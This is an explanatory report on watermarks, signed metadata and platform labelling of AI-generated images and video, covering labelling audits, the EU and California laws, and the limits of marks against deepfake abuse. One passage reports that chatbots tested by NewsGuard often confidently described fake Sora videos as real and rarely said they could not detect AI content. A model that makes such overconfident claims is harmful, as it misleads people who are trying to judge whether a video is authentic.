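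In a test documented in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post posted an AI video whose credentials had survived download on eight major social platforms. All eight stripped the credentials from the file. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and they had to open the description to see the notice. This is the most damaging result for signed metadata, because the platforms removed it during normal processing, without any attempt by the Post to deceive.

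Viewers could not rely on chatbots to identify fake videos either. In NewsGuard's tests, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of fake videos made with Sora, although OpenAI makes both products. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers included a warning that it could not detect AI content, compared with 10% of Gemini's and 13% of Grok's. More often, the chatbots' answers confidently described the fake videos as real.

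OpenAI decided in March 2026 to shut Sora down, and it has been unavailable since 26 April. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to the cost of the computing power Sora used, not to abuse. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported later in the year that the company planned to bring it back. xAI and Google had kept their own video tools running, so people who wanted to make fakes could use those instead. Videos people had already saved from Sora are still in circulation, with or without their marks.

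### How many tools add a mark that outsiders can read

The public can use a hidden mark only if people outside the company can check for it. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with large audiences, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and the maker of Grok. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven of the 13 did not appear to have one, even though California law had just begun to require it. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every image from the company's own tool.

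This counts detectors, not marks. A company without a public detector may still mark its output, and a detector can fail because the mark is missing or because the detector is bad. In each case, a journalist or victim can't use a detector to identify the output. The 13 were also large companies with reputations to protect, so smaller services probably do worse.

The European Commission publishes a list of companies that have signed its voluntary code on marking AI content. By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the section for toolmakers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux (European Commission (2026)). xAI, Midjourney and ElevenLabs were not on the list. A company can comply with the law without signing, and ElevenLabs is one of Google's SynthID partners, so absence from the list doesn't prove that a tool adds no mark. Signing also doesn't change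 copies of Flux that people downloaded before Black Forest Labs signed.

Text watermarks are mostly outside the scope of image and voice abuse, but they show how quickly a large company can adopt a watermark. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared eight developers and found no text watermark at Anthropic and none in use at OpenAI. A year later, according to Dao and colleagues, Anthropic was using a version of Google's text watermark in Claude, and OpenAI offered developers its own as an option.

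### What platforms do with the marks

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on social networks to read the marks and display a label. Several networks have promised to do this since 2024. Indicator has tested those promises twice by posting AI images and videos and checking whether the networks labeled them.

In its first audit, over three weeks in the autumn of 2025, Indicator published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%, according to *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label pictures from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos that people had made with its own tool.

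Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, from March 2026, which tested platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from IPTC, the body that sets technical standards for news photographs, explains much of the pattern.

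| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose output it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

Two thirds is about what one would expect from a platform that reads the marks of two out of three companies. OpenAI and Google attach C2PA records, but they use different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. Meta writes an older, simpler tag into its files, which LinkedIn does not read. Instagram, which Meta owns, seems to read only that tag. These failures all occur without any skilled tampering. IPTC recommends that every generator attach both kinds of record, which would take little work and would probably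 raise labeling rates faster than any advance in watermarking.

Part of the improvement between the audits came from Google, which had begun to attach its records more consistently. The audits also used different sets of posts, so the change from 33% to the March figures does not precisely measure how much the platforms improved.

Indicator's posts were an easy test because they came straight from tools whose makers had promised to mark them, and the uploader was not trying to hide anything. AI Forensics instead checked ordinary users' posts among the top search results on TikTok and Instagram. About half of the TikTok posts with AI images had a label, as did 23% on Instagram (only three of 13 posts). TikTok's score may be higher than in Indicator's audits because users can label their own posts, and someone who runs an account that is open about using AI has little reason not to. People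 who want to deceive will not volunteer a label, so the labelling rate for deceptive posts is presumably lower than either group found.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative tools to mark their output in a form that software can read. New tools have had to comply since 2 August 2026 and older ones since 2 December. Files in circulation before August do not need a mark, according to the law firm Cobalt (2026). A company that fails to mark its output can be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky notes.

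Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires toolmakers to add a hidden mark, and anyone who uses a tool to publish a deepfake or certain texts on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used (European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*). Neither duty applies to a social network that merely carries the file, so a platform could strip every mark, as eight did in the Washington Post's test, without breaching Article 50. People often describe the law as broader than this. For example, EBU Spotlight, a site for journalists run by the European Broadcasting Union, reported that all AI-generated content in the EU now needs a label.

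The voluntary code calls for toolmakers to combine signed metadata with a hidden mark, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Combining them makes sense because a hidden mark may survive when a platform strips the metadata, while the metadata can carry more detail. Common technical standards for marking were still in preparation on the day the duty began to apply to older tools, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The same report describes a Polish office that opened on 28 October as the first national body in the EU ready to enforce the Act.

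California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and legislators amended it on 30 September. The original version covered tools with more than a million monthly users. It required a hidden disclosure in every image, video and recording, a free public detector, and the option of a visible label (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026)). The amendment removed the size threshold, so the Act now covers any generative tool that the public can use in California. It also dropped the visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The Act still requires the hidden disclosure, which must identify the company, the tool and its version, the time, and whether the tool made the file or altered it.

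In August, Morgan Lewis described a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day, or about $1.8 million for one violation that lasts a year. That is a large sum for a start-up but a small one for Google. Only state and local authorities can sue.

California also addresses the gap in the European law. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data in uploaded files and show it to users, and sites that distribute generative tools may not knowingly offer one that lacks the hidden disclosure. The second rule seems to cover hosts of downloadable models, and if the state enforces it, it could reach tools whose makers never intended to mark anything. The word "knowingly" may limit it a good deal, since these hosts have often waited for complaints before checking a model.

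China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, more than a year before California's platform duties begin. Providers must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead, and a hidden record in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the record and warn viewers. An audit like Indicator's, but of Chinese platforms, would help show whether regulating both providers and platforms raises the share of fakes with a label.

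### What a mark could reduce

Marks are most likely to help against deception. Someone who learns in time that a video of a politician is synthetic may not believe it or pass it on. But each step loses some of the fakes. Suppose that half of all deceptive videos come from tools that add a mark, that 80% of those marks survive, that platforms label half of the surviving ones, and that half of viewers notice the label and believe it. Only the third figure resembles anything that anyone has measured, and the rest are invented. The labels would then correct

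0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1

or 10% of the views that would otherwise have deceived someone. Doubling the platforms' labelling rate would double the result, and so would doubling the share of fakes that start with a mark. The second is much harder to do, because a person who plans a deception can choose a tool that adds no mark.

Partial labelling could also do harm, because people who get used to seeing labels on AI videos may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. If this effect is strong, a fake from an unmarked tool would deceive more people than it does now, which would cancel some of the benefit of labelling. IPTC quotes Maurice Jakesch, who studies online behaviour at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warning that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust.

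A mark can also help investigators trace a file to its source. If a company gives each customer a different signature, the detector can compare a picture with all of them. More signatures mean more chances of a false match, so the threshold has to rise, from 41 matches for one signature to 44 for a thousand. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that they could identify the right customer among 100,000 for 98% of unedited pictures, but only 40% after combined edits. By their estimate, a customer who made three such edited pictures would still be caught 80% of the time. Tracing is therefore well suited to catching repeat offenders, but it comes too late for the first victims, as it did with the Biden robocall.

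A label does much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake. Such pictures humiliate her even though the people who request them on 4chan, and many of those who see them later, know they are fake. A mark might help her convince an employer, a relative or a blackmailer's audience that a picture is fake. It adds nothing to a removal request under the Take It Down Act, which covers both real and synthetic pictures.

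Platforms could make better use of the marks by treating them as a reason to check consent. If an upload contains both nudity and an AI mark, the platform could hold it until someone confirms that the person shown either agreed or does not exist. This would delay some lawful adult content, but victims would not have to find the picture before the platform acts. X could have done this especially easily because it posted Grok's pictures itself and needed no detector to know where they came from.

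Such a check would miss most of the abuse described in earlier sections. Users of the 4chan board relied heavily on downloadable models, and anyone who runs one at home can leave out a mark, as users did with Stable Diffusion's first filter. A mark built into the model, like Stable Signature, is harder to leave out, but users could undo it or keep an older version, as happened with the changes in Stable Diffusion 2. Nudification sites have no reason to add a mark that could identify them. California's amended Act appears to cover these sites, but operators who ignored the EU's outright ban are unlikely to obey a rule about metadata.

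No published study has measured whether fewer people were deceived, or fewer images abused, after a tool began to mark its output. The European deadline of 2 December 2026 offers a chance to try, because many older tools had to start marking by then. Fact-checkers already collect deceptive images and videos, and they could record each month which ones contain a readable mark. If the share of fakes with a mark rises as more tools comply, at least some deceivers are still using compliant tools. If it doesn't, they have probably removed the marks or moved to tools that never added them.
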